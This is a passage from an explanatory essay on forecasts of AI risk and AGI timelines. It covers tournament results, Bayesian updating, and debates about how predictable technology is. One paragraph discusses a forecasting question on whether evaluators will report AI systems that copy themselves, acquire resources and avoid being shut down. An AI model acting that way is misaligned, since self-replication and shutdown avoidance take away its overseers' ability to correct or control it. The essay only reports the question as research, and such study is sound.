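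The participants read and discussed each other's arguments, made forecasts, and looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or an irreversible collapse) by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

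The project was about risk, and people can disagree about risk while agreeing about what engineers can build. The other medians show how far this was true of the participants.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
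| AI causes extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |

The two groups therefore almost agreed that people could build very capable AI this century. Some sceptics added that machines might still lack physical abilities, or leave a long tail of tasks to people. Those doubts concern feasibility, as does the groups' disagreement over how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant field. But the groups also disagreed about questions that no demonstration of general intelligence would settle: how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for a machine to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

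One of the best questions the researchers found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The answer would be much stronger evidence about what AI systems can do than about whether they would want to use their abilities that way.

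Under Bayes' rule, a single observation would rarely be enough to move a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%, because it would have to be about 200 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Evidence can even widen the gap between the two groups when both interpret it in the same way. For example, an observation ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to 1.2% and the concerned group's from 20% to 71%.

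### What forecasters got wrong

The 2022 tournament also included questions about the near future, so the institute could compare forecasts with events. One was whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and AI specialists 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025. Both groups had thought it unlikely, but the result favours the specialists' forecast because they gave it nearly four times the probability. One result is limited evidence about who will be right on AGI, and the institute could not tell from accuracy on near-term questions whether people with high or low estimates of long-term risk were better forecasters.

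For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked a larger panel about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

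Because of the condition, an expert who gave exactly these answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. The year by which that expert thought AGI more likely than not would be later than 2050. The definition sets a higher standard of skill than the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used, but does not require robots or a price of $25 an hour.

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) found that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the experts did, but it doesn't show how much earlier. Agents can reach a high benchmark score years before they can do a whole job reliably, so forecasters could underestimate the scores and still be right about when agents will be able to do whole jobs.

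### How much of the disagreement is about history?

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the deepest disagreement is about how technology changes over time rather than about AI systems themselves. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and divide them by how certain they are. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thinks each technology's S-curve gives way to a steeper one, considers this change inevitable, while Bostrom considers it likely.

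Sceptics also range from weak to strong. The forecaster Theodore Modis is a weak sceptic because he thinks long-range prediction is possible but expects growth to level off. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that such predictions are worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu has similar doubts and limited his analysis of AI to ten years.

Forecasters have wrongly predicted both runaway growth and plateaus. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had extended the growth of coal production to progress in general, predicted that technological change would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but it has since reached about 92%. Both men chose the shape of the curve before there was enough data to tell which shape was right.

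Beliefs about history can also influence forecasts that seem independent of them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on surveys of AI researchers instead of Kurzweil's curves. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised, and one survey had a response rate of only 31%. People who already took AGI seriously may have been more likely to attend and to answer.

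Fisher and Severini think science cannot settle three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether technological progress will accelerate, stay steady or stall. The Forecasting Research Institute's results partly support this view. Its two groups gave nearly the same probability to highly capable AI by 2100, but their dates for when AI would replace people as the main influence on events were 405 years apart. What the participants knew about neural networks does not easily explain that gap.

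But science can do more with these questions than Fisher and Severini allow. The first question hardly affects forecasts of AGI, which are mostly about behaviour. Farmer and Lafond measured how quickly forecasts of technology costs lose accuracy, which is evidence about how far ahead people can predict. Economists have also measured the pace of progress, and one study that Fisher and Severini cite found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep progress steady. If AI agents begin to reverse that decline, researchers should be able to see it in the same statistics.

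Strong transformationalists claim that the outcome is inevitable, so Fisher and Severini are right to place a heavy burden of proof on them. Anyone who claims that AGI is impossible should bear the same burden. Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in rapid progress can become self-reinforcing, because a company that expects its rivals to build AGI soon has a reason to spend more on building it first. If AGI then arrived early, that would not show that the original forecast was well supported, since the forecast would have helped bring it about.
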